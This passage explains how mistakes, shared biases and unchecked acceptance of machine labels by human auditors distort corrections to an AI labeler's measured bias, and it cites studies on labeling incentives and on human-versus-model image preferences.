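All these corrections move the result towards the human labels, so their value depends on the errors in those labels. Suppose the staff make random slips on 10% of audited replies, equally in both directions. The measured bias is still 3 points on average, but human and machine labels now differ on about 16% of replies instead of 8%. This doubles the variance and the number of audited replies needed for the same precision, so it would be worth paying up to twice as much per reply for labels without slips. Mistakes do even more harm in debiased training, where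 a single wrong correction can count 50 times.

A bias that the staff share with the labeler is more serious because comparing their labels doesn't reveal it. If the staff mark half of the warm, honest replies as manipulative, the human count is 2 points too high and the audit finds only 1 of the labeler's 3 points of bias. The corrected share is then 52% instead of 50%, and a larger audit only makes the company more certain of the wrong figure. The company also can't use unlabelled data to decide whose meaning of "manipulative" is the target, so some of the budget may be better spent on clarifying the concept first.

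Staff who see the machine's answer may also accept it without checking. If they approved half of the labels without reading the replies, the measured overcount would be 1.5 points. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) treats this as a problem of pay, because people who label with an AI tool's help put in effort only if they have a reason to. It jointly chooses how often an employer checks their work and which items they label, under one budget, and finds that this gives more precise estimates than ignoring incentives. A simpler precaution is to hide the machine's label until the person has answered.

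Even careful raters may not want what the developer wants. Pham and colleagues examined pairs of images on which people and the vision-language model disagreed. The model tended to choose images in the requested artistic style, while people tended to choose the more realistic image, even if the prompt had asked for a painting or the image left out a requested detail. The corrected loss treats each of these disagreements as the model's mistake and so trains the generator towards realism. If the developer wanted images that follow the prompt, some of those corrections made the labels worse.
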